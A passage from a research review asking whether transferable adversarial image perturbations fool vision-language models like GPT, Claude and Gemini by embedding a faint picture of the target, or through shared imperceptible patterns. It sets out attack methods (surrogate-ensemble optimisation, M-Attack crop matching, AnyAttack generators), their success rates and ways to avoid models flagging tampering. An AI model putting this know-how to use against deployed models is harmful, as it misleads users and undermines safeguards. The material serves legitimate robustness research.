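# Whether transferable adversarial perturbations work by drawing a faint picture of the target

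## Two explanations for why adversarial images transfer

An adversarial image is an ordinary image altered slightly so that a computer vision model misidentifies what it shows. For example, the model might describe a bicycle when given a photograph that a person still sees as a dog. Researchers first studied such images on classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. More recently, they have attacked vision-language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which take in an image and a question and answer in text.

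Some adversarial images also fool models that were not used to make them, which researchers call transfer. This matters in practice because the companies behind the most widely used models keep the models' internals secret, so an attacker has to prepare the image on other models and hope that it transfers. Often it does, and researchers disagree about why. One view is that the altered image contains a faint picture of the thing the model reports, which any competent viewer could in principle make out. The other is that the alteration exploits a weakness the models share, which is their reliance on certain patterns that people do not see or use.

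### How an attacker computes the alteration

A vision-language model typically begins with an image encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, often several hundred long. The language part of the model works from this list, called the image's embedding, and not from the pixels.

CLIP, which Alec Radford and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), is the encoder family that most of these attacks use. It pairs an image encoder with a text encoder and learns from images with captions. Training pulls the embeddings of a matching image and caption together and pushes mismatched ones apart. As a result, in the example that *Generative Models* (2026) gives, the words "a photo of a cat" end up close to actual photographs of cats. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and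 b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

This equals 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The attacker starts with two images. The source image is the ordinary photograph that will carry the alteration, and the target image shows what the model should report instead. The perturbation is the set of pixel changes that the attacker adds to the source. The aim is to give the altered source nearly the same embedding as the target. The model under attack, the victim, is usually closed, so the attacker cannot compute its embeddings. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, describe the standard way around this: open models, called surrogates, stand in for the victim, and similarity on the surrogates approximates similarity on the victim. (An attack computed on the victim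 itself is a white-box attack, and involves no transfer.)

Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, write the objective for several surrogates at once. With cosine similarity as the measure, it reads:

maximise over δ: (1/M) Σᵢ cos( Eᵢ(x + δ), Eᵢ(t) ), subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j

Here x is the source, t is the target, δ is the perturbation, and E₁ to E_M are the image encoders of the M surrogates. Averaging over several encoders discourages perturbations that work on only one of them.

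The pixel budget ε is the most that an attacker may raise or lower any color value in the image. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. Common choices of ε are 8 and 16, or about 3% and 6% of the full range. The attacker may change every value, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of them.

The attacker finds the perturbation δ in small repeated steps, starting from zero or random noise. At each step, the attacker feeds the altered image through the surrogates and computes the gradient, which shows whether raising each pixel value slightly would raise or lower the average similarity to the target. The attacker then moves every value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the similarity, and cuts back any change that exceeds ε. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, use this procedure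 in M-Attack, which adds random cropping. They mostly move each value by 1 per step, with a budget of 16 and 300 steps, so a value can reach its limit after 16 steps in the same direction. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, take 15,000 steps.

The target can also be a sentence. CLIP places texts and images in the same space, so the attacker can pull the source image towards the sentence's embedding. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) describes both versions and notes that a reference image gives more visually grounded guidance than text.

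All of these are targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance. Researchers usually score them by attack success rate, the share of altered images for which the victim's description is similar enough to a description of the target. An untargeted attack needs only some wrong answer. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) rates an attack on image captioning as stronger the less the caption matches the clean image. Untargeted attacks are much easier. Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of ten public figures to make each pass for one of the other nine. Four commercial models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the intended person in only 22% to 54%. Targeted attacks are more useful for comparing the two explanations because the victim's output describes something specific, and one can check whether that thing is visible in the image.

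### The picture explanation

The objective doesn't require a perturbation to look like the target, but both the objective and the budget allow it. For example, someone could reduce the target image's contrast until its values run only from −16 to +16, then add the result to the source. This would overlay a dim copy of the target on the photograph while staying within a budget of 16.

According to the picture explanation, a successful perturbation depicts the target at low contrast. It transfers because the victim model, like the surrogate models, has learned what the target looks like.

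Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* that a well-trained model must rely at least partly on features people can recognise, because people use those features to label the training images. A perturbation that fools the model will therefore probably alter some of them. Other models rely on many of the same features, so the perturbation will tend to fool those models too. On this account, a targeted attack adds features of the target, while an untargeted attack mostly weakens the contrast of features already in the image.

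The claim that perturbations transfer because they draw the target is stronger than the observation that one can see shapes in them. Zhang and colleagues started from an image of random pixels and optimised it towards the text "Elon Musk is smoking". The result contained a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette, along with legible fragments of the words, and the image generator in Grok turned it into a realistic picture of Musk smoking. The procedure can therefore draw its target when it starts from random pixels, but this example doesn't show how much drawing contributes to transfer when the perturbation has to overcome the content of a photograph.

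*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) has a similar gap. It shows amplified perturbations with coherent, target-like structure and takes this as a sign that the perturbation follows the target's meaning rather than merely fitting low-level noise specific to the surrogates. That may well be right, but it does not establish the picture explanation, because a pattern can be common to many models and closely tied to the target without being recognisable to a person. Amplification also makes the structure easier to see than it is in the attack itself, where the victim model receives the perturbation at its original strength and on top of another image.

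The picture explanation changes the kind of error, but the model is still wrong. If a photograph shows a dog at full contrast and a bicycle at a few percent of that contrast, the right description is a dog, perhaps with some odd marks. A model that outputs "a bicycle" has detected something that really is in the image but given it far too much weight.

Zhang and colleagues showed three commercial models a portrait of a woman next to a copy perturbed towards a man, and all three treated the portraits as showing different people. When asked which portrait someone had manipulated, the models correctly picked the perturbed copy because of its visible noise. They could detect evidence of tampering, but it did not correct their reading of the face.

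### The shared-weakness explanation

The best-known version of the rival view comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Take a task with two classes, and let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

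E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it remains useful even when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every image:

E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary images, but a tiny change to the pixels can make it indicate the wrong label.

Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, and non-robust features can improve accuracy as much as robust ones, so the classifier learns both. A second classifier, trained on different images of the same kind, will probably learn many of the same non-robust features, because they are properties of the data rather than of any one network. A perturbation that reverses these features for the first classifier then reverses them for the second too. Ilyas and colleagues support this account by training classifiers on images in which only the perturbation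 matches the label.

Other versions of this explanation point to different similarities between models. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) suggests that models may draw similar boundaries between classes, or that the sets of directions in which they are vulnerable may overlap. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that networks with similar training data and objectives learn to map similar inputs to similar outputs, even if their internal workings differ. In the extreme case where two networks compute the same function, any change to the pixels must affect their outputs in the same way.

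That argument explains transfer well, but it applies just as much to a faint drawing of a bicycle as to a pattern no person could see. In this report, the shared-weakness explanation also assumes that people do not see or use the patterns that cause transfer. The definition of a non-robust feature does not imply this, since it concerns only how easily a feature flips, not human vision. Ilyas and colleagues do describe such features as incomprehensible to people, but that claim needs separate evidence.

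The two explanations are easy to conflate, and Zhang and colleagues use both. When reviewing earlier work, they attribute transfer to low-level representations that different architectures share. Later, they suggest that visible features of the target may partly explain transfer, and that the perturbations operate at the level of concepts.

### A mixture of the two

Both explanations could be partly true. Ilyas et al. and Menn et al. each say their findings do not exclude other causes. In the simplest mixture, a perturbation contains both a dim outline of the target and patterns invisible to people, and each moves the embedding part of the way.

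Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that some non-robust features respond to accidental patterns in the dataset that are unrelated to how the object looks, while others respond to small pieces of its real appearance, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A perturbation made only of such fragments of a cat may look meaningless to a person. If this is common, "picture" and "hidden pattern" are two ends of a scale, and where an attack falls on it may depend on the perturbation budget.

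### Where the explanations predict different results

The simplest test is to ask people what they see in the perturbations. If the picture explanation is right, viewers should be able to name the target from the perturbation alone, and the perturbations they recognize most easily should transfer best. If the shared-weakness explanation is right, viewers should do little better than chance, or their success should be unrelated to how well the perturbations transfer.

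Shrinking the perturbation budget is another way to test the two explanations. If the attack works by drawing a faint picture of the target, it should stop fooling victim models at about the budget where people can no longer make out the picture. An attack that relies on patterns people can't see could keep working at smaller budgets.

People might also be swayed by a perturbation without being able to say why. Elsayed and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), reason that one that transfers may carry real information about the target class. If so, people's judgements should shift towards the target, at least when they see the image only briefly. Under the shared-weakness explanation, the perturbation should affect people no more than meaningless noise of the same strength.

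Some attacks have a goal with no particular appearance, such as making a model comply with a harmful request. The picture explanation predicts that these attacks will transfer poorly, because there is nothing to draw. The shared-weakness explanation gives no reason to expect them to transfer worse than other attacks. Poor transfer would be weaker evidence for the picture explanation than good transfer would be against it, because some failures could have another cause. Gupta and colleagues argue that attacks on a model's internal representations should fail to transfer unless the two models' representations are aligned, which would predict some of the same failures.

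Finally, one can skip the optimisation and lay a faint copy of the target over the source, within the same pixel budget. This overlay control should succeed about as often as the optimised attack if depiction matters, and much less often if hidden patterns do. A moderate gap would be harder to interpret, since an optimiser might also do better just by drawing the target better, putting its most recognisable parts where they are easiest to see against the photograph.

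## M-Attack and the visible shapes in its perturbations

For vision-language models, much of the evidence that perturbations draw their target comes from M-Attack, which Li and colleagues released in March 2025. They had studied perturbations that failed against commercial models and concluded that these lacked clear content from the target, so they designed an attack to add it. M-Attack succeeded far more often than earlier attacks, and its perturbations contain textures and shapes from the target. It is harder to tell whether the shapes explain its success, because the steps that make them clearer also have other effects.

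### How M-Attack matches crops

Earlier attacks such as AttackVLM (2023) compare the whole altered source with the whole target at every step. M-Attack instead crops a new random rectangle at each step, covering between half and all of the altered source, and enlarges it to full size. The attacker can crop the target too or leave it whole. The attacker then raises the average similarity between the two across three CLIP encoders, changing only the pixels inside the source crop. Pixels near the centre fall inside almost every crop, so content from the target tends to build up there.

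A crop of half the image's area enlarges its contents by about 40%, and most crops also shift them. A pattern that raises the similarity only at one exact size and position loses its effect at the next step, while a pattern that works at many sizes and positions keeps growing. A drawing of a bicycle can work at many sizes and positions because it remains recognizable when it is enlarged or moved slightly. Some textures that are meaningless to people could also have this property.

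The three encoders are vision transformers, which cut an image into a grid of square patches and process each patch as a unit. Their patch widths are 14, 16 and 32 pixels. Li and colleagues observe that the encoders with small patches give the perturbation finer detail, while the encoder with large patches preserves more of the overall structure.

They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without source cropping, most attacks failed, but leaving the target whole made little difference. Dropping the ensemble cut success by about 40%. When each crop covered only 10% to 40% of the source, success fell from 95% to 57% on GPT-4o and to zero on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

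### Success rates, and what counts as a success

Li and colleagues tested M-Attack on 100 pairs of source and target images with a perturbation budget of 16. It succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest earlier attack in their comparison, from *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), reached 42%, 48% and 23% on the same models. AttackVLM never exceeded 2%. The three models attacked are now several generations old.

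A second language model rates the similarity of the victim's descriptions of the altered source and the target from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counts as a success. The judge's instructions define a score between 0.3 and 0.5 as "same general theme but different descriptions", so an attack can count as a success when the two descriptions share only a theme.

Li and colleagues added a stricter measure, the keyword matching rate. People label each target with a few keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and a language model checks how many of them, or their synonyms, appear in the victim model's description of the altered image. With M-Attack, GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords for 82% of images, at least half for 54%, and all of them for 13%.

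The successor, M-Attack-V2, comes from the same group. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues test both attacks on recent models, again with 100 pairs and a budget of 16:

| Victim | M-Attack, success rate | M-Attack-V2, success rate | M-Attack-V2, all keywords matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 18% |
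| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 35% |

Adding two surrogates from outside the CLIP family, the image encoder DINOv2 and a small open vision-language model, raised V2's success rate to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol.

Differences of a few points in these results mean little. Elsewhere in the paper, V2 scores 68% on GPT-6 Astra and 58% on GPT-6 Luna at what appear to be the same settings. A larger run with 1,000 pairs gave 53% on Astra, 52% on Sol and 61% on Luna. V2 still beat every earlier attack in that run. The best of those reached 36% on the same three models.

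### Why M-Attack-V2 averages over crops

Zhao and colleagues started from the observation that successive gradients in M-Attack have a cosine similarity close to zero. This is odd because successive crops usually share many pixels, which their gradients would be expected to push in similar directions. They attribute the low similarity mainly to the patch grid. When the crop moves slightly, every patch contains different pixels, so the encoder's gradient changes sharply. Cropping the target adds to the problem because the attacker's target embedding then changes at every step.

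They model the gradient from crop k as the sum of two parts:

gₖ = μ + ξₖ

The shared part, μ, is the average gradient over all possible crops. The crop-specific part, ξₖ, is whatever remains, and it averages to zero over all crops. V2 computes the gradients of K crops at each step, normally ten, and averages them:

(1/K) Σₖ gₖ = μ + (1/K) Σₖ ξₖ

Every crop contributes the same μ, so averaging leaves it at full size. The crop-specific parts point in different directions and largely cancel. If σ² is the variance of a single crop's gradient and ρ is the average correlation between the crop-specific parts, the variance of the average is at most:

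σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) ρσ²

If the crop-specific parts are uncorrelated, ten crops cut the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third. If they are correlated, the second term limits how far adding crops can reduce the variance.

V2 also pulls the source towards two extra images that resemble the target, as well as towards the target itself. It carries gradients over from earlier steps and uses four CLIP encoders instead of three. With all these changes, the similarity between successive gradients rose from near zero to about 0.2. Averaging over crops had the most consistent effect. Without it, success fell from 68% to 57% on GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 44% on GPT-6 Luna. Carrying gradients over helped on Luna but made no clear difference on Astra.

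Zhao and colleagues describe μ as the signal that injects the target and call it semantically consistent. The mathematics shows only that μ is common to different crops of one image, as measured on the surrogates. It does not show that μ is common to different models, or that a person would recognise anything in it.

### The case that visible content matters

Li and colleagues' first piece of evidence is that, in the unsuccessful perturbations of earlier attacks, the values of the pixel changes were distributed almost uniformly across the permitted range. They take this as a sign that the perturbations lacked structure and detail.

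The distribution of values is weak evidence for that conclusion. It records how often each value occurs but not where, so shuffling all the pixels of a faint drawing would leave it unchanged. Li and colleagues also show heat maps in which whole-image matching spreads its changes evenly and cropping concentrates them towards the centre. These are more relevant, but evenly spread changes could still form a picture that fills the frame.

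Li and colleagues' second piece of evidence is stronger. They compared versions of the attack with and without cropping, and measured how similar the altered source image became to the target on the surrogate models. Matching whole image to whole image gave the highest similarity but the lowest success rate on the victim models. Their conference poster lists over-reliance on this kind of similarity among the faults of failed attacks.

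This result shows that a perturbation can match the target's embedding very closely on the surrogates while hardly affecting other models. Many of the patterns that fool CLIP encoders must therefore be specific to those encoders. This counts against any version of the shared-weakness explanation in which whatever fools one model will generally fool another. The result doesn't show whether the patterns that do transfer are pictures or just patterns that more models share.

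Third, Zhao and colleagues compare typical successes and failures of V2 and report that shapes from the target are clearer in the successful perturbations. This is the most direct support for the picture explanation in either paper, but it rests on a small set of examples. They do not report how many perturbations they inspected, or whether the people assessing the shapes knew which attacks had succeeded. They also note that the successes tended to have neater targets, with the subject near the centre. A single centred object is easier to draw, but it is probably also easier for an encoder to represent and for the judge to match.

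In *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026) found that M-Attack's success rate on GPT-5 rose from 73.8% with the full target image to 81.4% when they cropped the target to its main object. They explain the increase by CLIP's difficulty with scenes that contain many objects, whose embeddings mix the objects together. This explanation does not require the perturbation to depict anything.

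Yao and colleagues make their own version of the argument from visible content. They hold that an altered image transfers better when it stays close to the distribution of natural images, because the surrogate and victim models both learned from such images. To test this, they scored images from earlier attacks for naturalness and found that the success rate on GPT-5 was 14.7% in the lowest-scoring group, 36.2% in the middle group and 52.3% in the highest.

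The naturalness score, however, measures how confident a classifier built on the surrogates remains after further small changes to the image. A high score may simply mean that the perturbation does not depend on exact pixel values, which would help it transfer whether or not it looked natural. The groups also mix images from different attacks, which differ in many other ways.

### AnyAttack and its template-like patterns

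In AnyAttack, Zhang, Ye and colleagues instead trained a generator, a neural network that takes the target's embedding, a list of 512 numbers from one CLIP encoder, and outputs a perturbation. They trained it on LAION-400M, a very large collection of web images. For each training image, the generator produced a perturbation, which the researchers added to random, unrelated images. Training adjusted the generator so that the encoder gave each altered image nearly the same embedding as the training image behind its perturbation, and a different embedding from those of the other images in the batch.

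The method adds the perturbation to several different images at once to make it less dependent on any one source. The generator is then trained further on a smaller dataset, optionally with extra encoders as surrogates. In one classification task, the extra encoders raised the attack's accuracy from 17.5% to 44.8%. The trained generator can produce a perturbation for a new target in a single pass, with no step-by-step optimisation.

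AnyAttack's generator never receives the source image. Its perturbation has to pull the embedding towards the target whatever the photograph, so it cannot use features of the source, such as a curved edge. This may be why Li and colleagues found template-like disturbances in AnyAttack's images, which they describe as rough shapes that lack fine detail and contrast sharply with the photograph. M-Attack can adapt to the source at every step, and its changes are harder to notice.

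Yao and colleagues show amplified perturbations from several attacks, with a photograph of shoes as the source and a giraffe as the target. AnyAttack's perturbation contains the outline of a giraffe, and M-Attack's contains giraffe-like patterns. Chain-of-Attack, which also uses a captioning model, produces noise with no recognisable content. Across the whole test set, Chain-of-Attack succeeded against GPT-5 in 9.6% of cases, AnyAttack in 24.5% and M-Attack in 73.8%.

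The two attacks with visible giraffe content transfer better than the one without it, as the picture explanation predicts. But the attack that produced an outline did much worse than the one that produced patterns. If the example is typical, a recognisable outline is not enough for reliable transfer. The picture explanation could still hold if a giraffe's coat identifies it better than its outline does. Testing this would require measuring how well each perturbation depicts its target without looking at how often it succeeds.

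### How victims describe the altered images

If a perturbation contains a faint picture, the victim models' descriptions might mention it. Li and colleagues examined the failures of three earlier attacks and counted answers that used vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract". These made up from 6% of failures, for AttackVLM on GPT-4o, to 76%, for AnyAttack on Gemini 2.0. They infer that the models detected something unusual but could not interpret it. Gemini gave vague answers in at least 45% of failures for every attack, and the other two models never did so in more than 29%, so the rate depends heavily on the victim as well as the perturbation.

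Commercial models' outputs have included similar descriptions of images perturbed by other attacks. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) reproduces answers that mention a "dream-like filter" and an "almost painterly quality". These phrases describe a texture over the whole image and do not suggest that the model detected a second picture.

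GPT-5 came closer to describing a second picture in an example from Yao and colleagues. They used AnyAttack to perturb an image of a piano towards a horse, and GPT-5's answer mentioned a horse and used the word "overlaid". If the picture explanation is right, the image contains a faint horse on top of a piano, so this answer is close to correct. The usual scoring would still count the attack as successful.

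Yao and colleagues therefore also report a stealthy success rate, which excludes any answer containing a warning word such as "overlay", "artifact", "noise pattern" or "tampered". On GPT-5, excluding these answers lowered M-Attack's success rate from 73.8% to 54.5% and AnyAttack's from 24.5% to 11.2%, so about a quarter of M-Attack's successes and more than half of AnyAttack's came with some sign that the model had detected the alteration. The figures do not separate answers containing "overlay", which suggests a second picture, from those containing "noise pattern", which suggests there was none.

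The study also asked models whether an image was adversarial, with a prompt that listed typical signs of tampering. GPT-5 flagged 97% of M-Attack's images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 1% of them, and it was also the commercial model that M-Attack fooled least often in the study, at 12.4%. Claude 3.5 flagged 97% of AnyAttack's images but still followed the target in only 7.0% of cases, so in that instance it registered the perturbation without reading the target from it. This complicates one possible explanation of the M-Attack result, that a faint picture had little effect on Claude 3.5 because the model barely registered low-contrast content.

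V2 succeeded against OpenAI's o3 in 98% of cases, even though o3 can crop and enlarge parts of an image while it reasons, which might be expected to help it tell a faint overlay from a real object. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, o3 called the image "glitchy". In others, it marked the central area as uncertain and zoomed in on it, but still gave an answer close to the target.

Cropping concentrates the perturbation in the centre, so o3 was inspecting the right place. If that area contained a faint picture, enlarging the area could well have strengthened the wrong answer, because the picture would have filled more of the view. The same would be true of a hidden pattern, since V2 optimises the perturbation to work on enlarged crops.

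### Whether the shapes cause the transfer

It is hard to credit the shapes with the transfer, mainly because cropping and ensembles also reduce overfitting. An attacker who optimises against a few encoders can exploit quirks that only those encoders have, much as a student can memorise the answers to one practice exam. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison explicit by treating the surrogates as training data and the victim as the test.

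They computed perturbations on ensembles of 1 to 64 image classifiers with a budget of 8, and found that the success rate on other classifiers followed this pattern:

success rate = α log T + C

T is the number of surrogates, and α and C depend on the victim and the target class. Each doubling of the ensemble therefore adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. With CLIP encoders as surrogates, the success rate passed 90% on GPT-4o. The perturbations also reportedly became easier to interpret as the ensemble grew.

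This pattern is what we would expect if clearer pictures transfer better, but a larger ensemble could separately produce both the clearer pictures and the better transfer. Averaging may make the perturbation look more like the target because all the models respond to real features of the target, among other things. Other patterns shared by the models would also remain, and they could account for much of the transfer. Liu and colleagues found that a plain average of the gradients of many ordinary classifiers shrank towards zero, and they conjecture that these gradients lack meaningful content and point in nearly random directions. They needed an optimiser that favours agreement between models to make large ensembles work.

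Cropping raises the same problem, but Li and colleagues' comparison of transformations narrows the possible explanations. Rotating or shifting the source helped in much the same way as cropping, while random changes of colour did not. If any kind of variety were enough to prevent overfitting, the colour changes should have helped more. One possible reason for the difference is that only movement breaks a pattern's alignment with the patch grid. Another is that recognisable shapes survive movement, so optimising a perturbation to survive movement will tend to produce them.

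Results from Yao and colleagues' own attack partly separate the effect of a natural appearance from that of local matching. The attack uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in small steps, to keep the altered image close to natural photographs, and matches selected regions of the source to regions of the target. The full method succeeded on GPT-5 in 78.6% of cases. Without the diffusion model, and with a budget of 16, it still succeeded in 75.5%. With the diffusion model but without the changing regional targets, the success rate fell to 22.8%, although a standard measure of image quality hardly changed.

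Nearly all of the transfer in this attack therefore depended on matching regions, and keeping the image natural added little. This is evidence against Yao and colleagues' claim that naturalness itself is vital. It is weaker evidence against the picture explanation, because a perturbation can depict a horse without making the whole image look like a natural photograph.

The attack's success depends on which surrogates are used, which is harder to explain if the perturbation is a picture that any competent viewer could read. Zhao and colleagues ran V2 with only two surrogates at a time. Attacks made with two 32-pixel-patch CLIP encoders fooled Claude 3.7 in 70% of cases, compared with 6% for two 14-pixel-patch encoders. On GPT-4o, the 32-pixel pair succeeded in 79% of cases and the 14-pixel pair in 94%. When Li and colleagues removed the 32-pixel encoder from M-Attack, success on Claude 3.5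 fell from 26% to 3%, while success on GPT-4o barely changed.

The shared-weakness explanation easily accounts for this, because each victim would be vulnerable to patterns from surrogates that process images as it does. Li and colleagues suggest that Claude responds to coherent overall structure and GPT-4o to fine detail, which is closer to the picture explanation. Both could be right, but their suggestion means that the two models respond to different kinds of picture, which is a weaker claim than the original picture explanation.

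A model's general ability does not seem to determine how well M-Attack works on it, either. The attack's success fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The researchers used different judges for the older and newer models, though that is unlikely to explain changes of this size in opposite directions. A model with better vision might read a faint picture more easily, or might be better at recognising that it is faint and discounting it, so the picture explanation does not clearly predict whether such a model would be easier or harder to fool.

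Amplification is a problem here too. Li and colleagues multiplied the perturbations by five for their figures and raised sharpness and colour saturation by half. A change of 16 becomes 80, and sharpening strengthens edges in particular. Neither M-Attack paper reports a test in which people tried to name the target from the perturbation. Participants in V2's human studies judged only which images looked altered.

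A last reason for caution is that the usual similarity threshold for success is low. Li and colleagues repeated their test on 1,000 images and varied the threshold. On GPT-4o, M-Attack's success rate was 87% at the usual threshold of 0.3, 61% at 0.5 and 23% at 0.8. The judge is told to give scores of 0.5 and above only to descriptions with the same subject, so M-Attack did convey the subject in most cases. AnyAttack's success rate fell from 42% at 0.3 to 8% at 0.5, so most of its successes at the usual threshold shared no more than a general theme with the target.

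Loose keyword matches should also be given less weight. AttackVLM almost never succeeds on GPT-6 Astra, yet about 14% of the descriptions of AttackVLM's images match at least a quarter of the target's keywords, presumably because unrelated photographs often share something like a person or a tree. V2 matches every keyword in only 20% of cases on the same model. A figure that shows a detailed shape next to a success rate of 60% can therefore suggest that the attack conveys more of the target than it usually does.

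*V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found further limits with a more precise task, in which the attacker had to change one object in the model's answer, for example from a banana to an apple. Existing attacks, including M-Attack, did poorly. The paper attributes this to the patch features these attacks target, which mix in context from the whole image. Targeting internal features with less of this mixing improved success by an average of 36%. M-Attack's objective compares large crops and does not tie the target's content to any particular object, so we would expect it to struggle with this task whether its perturbations were faint pictures or hidden patterns.

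## Averaging perturbations from 270 classifiers

In 2023, Menn and colleagues tested whether people could name what they saw in a perturbation, which the later M-Attack papers did not do. They used an older type of model, classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. When they averaged perturbations from many classifiers and magnified the result, people could usually name the object in it. The averaged perturbations also fooled new classifiers far more often than ordinary perturbations did. However, nearly all of these results come from untargeted attacks, so the object people recognised was the one already in the source image.

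### How averaging isolates what classifiers share

A perturbation computed on one ImageNet classifier usually looks like noise. Menn and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. The gradient behind it is noisy, and each network has learned only some of the features that identify an object, so its perturbation shows only fragments. If different networks have different noise and different fragments, averaging their perturbations should cancel the noise and put the fragments together. The average is:

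V(x) = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢ(x + Nᵢⱼ)

Here x is the source image, Vᵢ is the perturbation computed on model i, and Nᵢⱼ is a fresh sample of faint random noise. Menn and colleagues used m = 270 models and n = 10 noisy copies of the image per model, so each final perturbation is the average of 2,700 perturbations.

The analysis of averaging over crops in M-Attack-V2 carries over, except that the part to be cancelled now has two sources:

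Vᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bᵢⱼ

Here μ is common to all the models, aᵢ is peculiar to model i, and bᵢⱼ changes with the noise sample. If aᵢ and bᵢⱼ are independent and average to zero, the variance left after averaging is:

σₐ²/m + σ_b²/(mn)

Averaging over 270 models shrinks the model-specific part by a factor of about 16 (the square root of 270). Adding noisy copies reduces only the second term, so it cannot replace adding models. The cancellation is probably weaker in practice, because the networks were trained on the same photographs and many have similar designs.

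The part that remains after averaging may not be recognisable to people. An earlier version of the work, *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022), averaged perturbations over 1,000 noisy copies on a single network and found a faint checkerboard. This is consistent with the formula, because averaging over noise leaves aᵢ unchanged. If many networks had a similar quirk, it would also remain after averaging over models.

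The noisy copies might also have created the readable features instead of uncovering them. Averaging a classifier's gradient over noisy copies gives the gradient of a smoothed version of that classifier. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) notes that such gradients tend to look sharper than ordinary ones. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found that changing an image to raise a smoothed classifier's score for a class makes the image look like that class.

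Menn and colleagues therefore averaged over models again without adding noise. The objects were still visible, though less distinct, so the noise was not their only source.

### What people could read and what fooled the classifiers

The main experiment used 200 photographs, ten from each of 20 classes such as great white shark, teapot, pizza and daisy. Menn and colleagues set aside four classifiers for testing: VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and BN-Inception. They tried three gradient-based attacks. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) changes the image in small steps, here altering each pixel value by at most 2% of the full range, or about 5 out of 255. The other two, Carlini-Wagner (CW) and DeepFool, search for a small perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction.

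The human test used only the averaged BIM perturbations. The researchers inverted each one and rescaled it to match the brightness and contrast of a typical ImageNet photograph. Since no value in the perturbation could exceed 2% of the range, this must have magnified it roughly tenfold or more. Twelve people viewed each quarter of the set and assigned every perturbation one of the 20 classes. Excluding the highest and lowest score in each group, the average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for random guessing.

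Attackers normally clip an altered image to keep every pixel between the minimum and maximum brightness. Clipping leaves traces of the photograph's bright and dark areas in the perturbation, so Menn and colleagues skipped it to keep the source image out of what people saw.

They used VGG-16 to classify the object in both single-model and averaged perturbations, but ran the human test only on the averaged ones. To compare attack strength, they made all the perturbations equally large by keeping only the sign of each value and setting its magnitude to 2% of the range.

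| | BIM | CW | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-model accuracy with single-model perturbation | 63.3% | 77.0% | 68.3% |
| Test-model accuracy with averaged perturbation | 13.2% | 19.7% | 15.2% |
| VGG-16 names the object from single-model perturbation | 5.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| VGG-16 names the object from averaged perturbation | 56.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |

On unaltered photographs the test models were right 81.8% of the time, and random noise of the same size made no real difference.

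The single-model perturbations all came from ResNet-50, so the averages in the first row leave out the results on ResNet-50 itself, which are white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, the single-model BIM perturbation cut accuracy to zero, while the averaged one cut it only to 13.0%. Averaging made the attack somewhat weaker against ResNet-50 but much stronger against the other models. Cropping had a similar tradeoff in M-Attack.

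The single-model BIM perturbations still lowered the accuracy of the other three classifiers by about 18 points, even though VGG-16 classified the perturbations themselves no better than chance. Menn and colleagues would say that the perturbations contained recognisable fragments buried in noise, but patterns that people cannot see would explain the result equally well.

The perturbations in which people could recognize the object were also not quite the ones that fooled the classifiers. People saw the perturbations' full range of values, so the object could stand out from a weaker background. The attack test kept only the sign of each value, so the faintest background value counted as much as the strongest edge of the object.

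### The masking effect and the generation effect

In the untargeted attacks, the averaged perturbations resemble a photographic negative of the object in the source image. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. Adding the negative to the photograph lowers the contrast of the features that identify the object.

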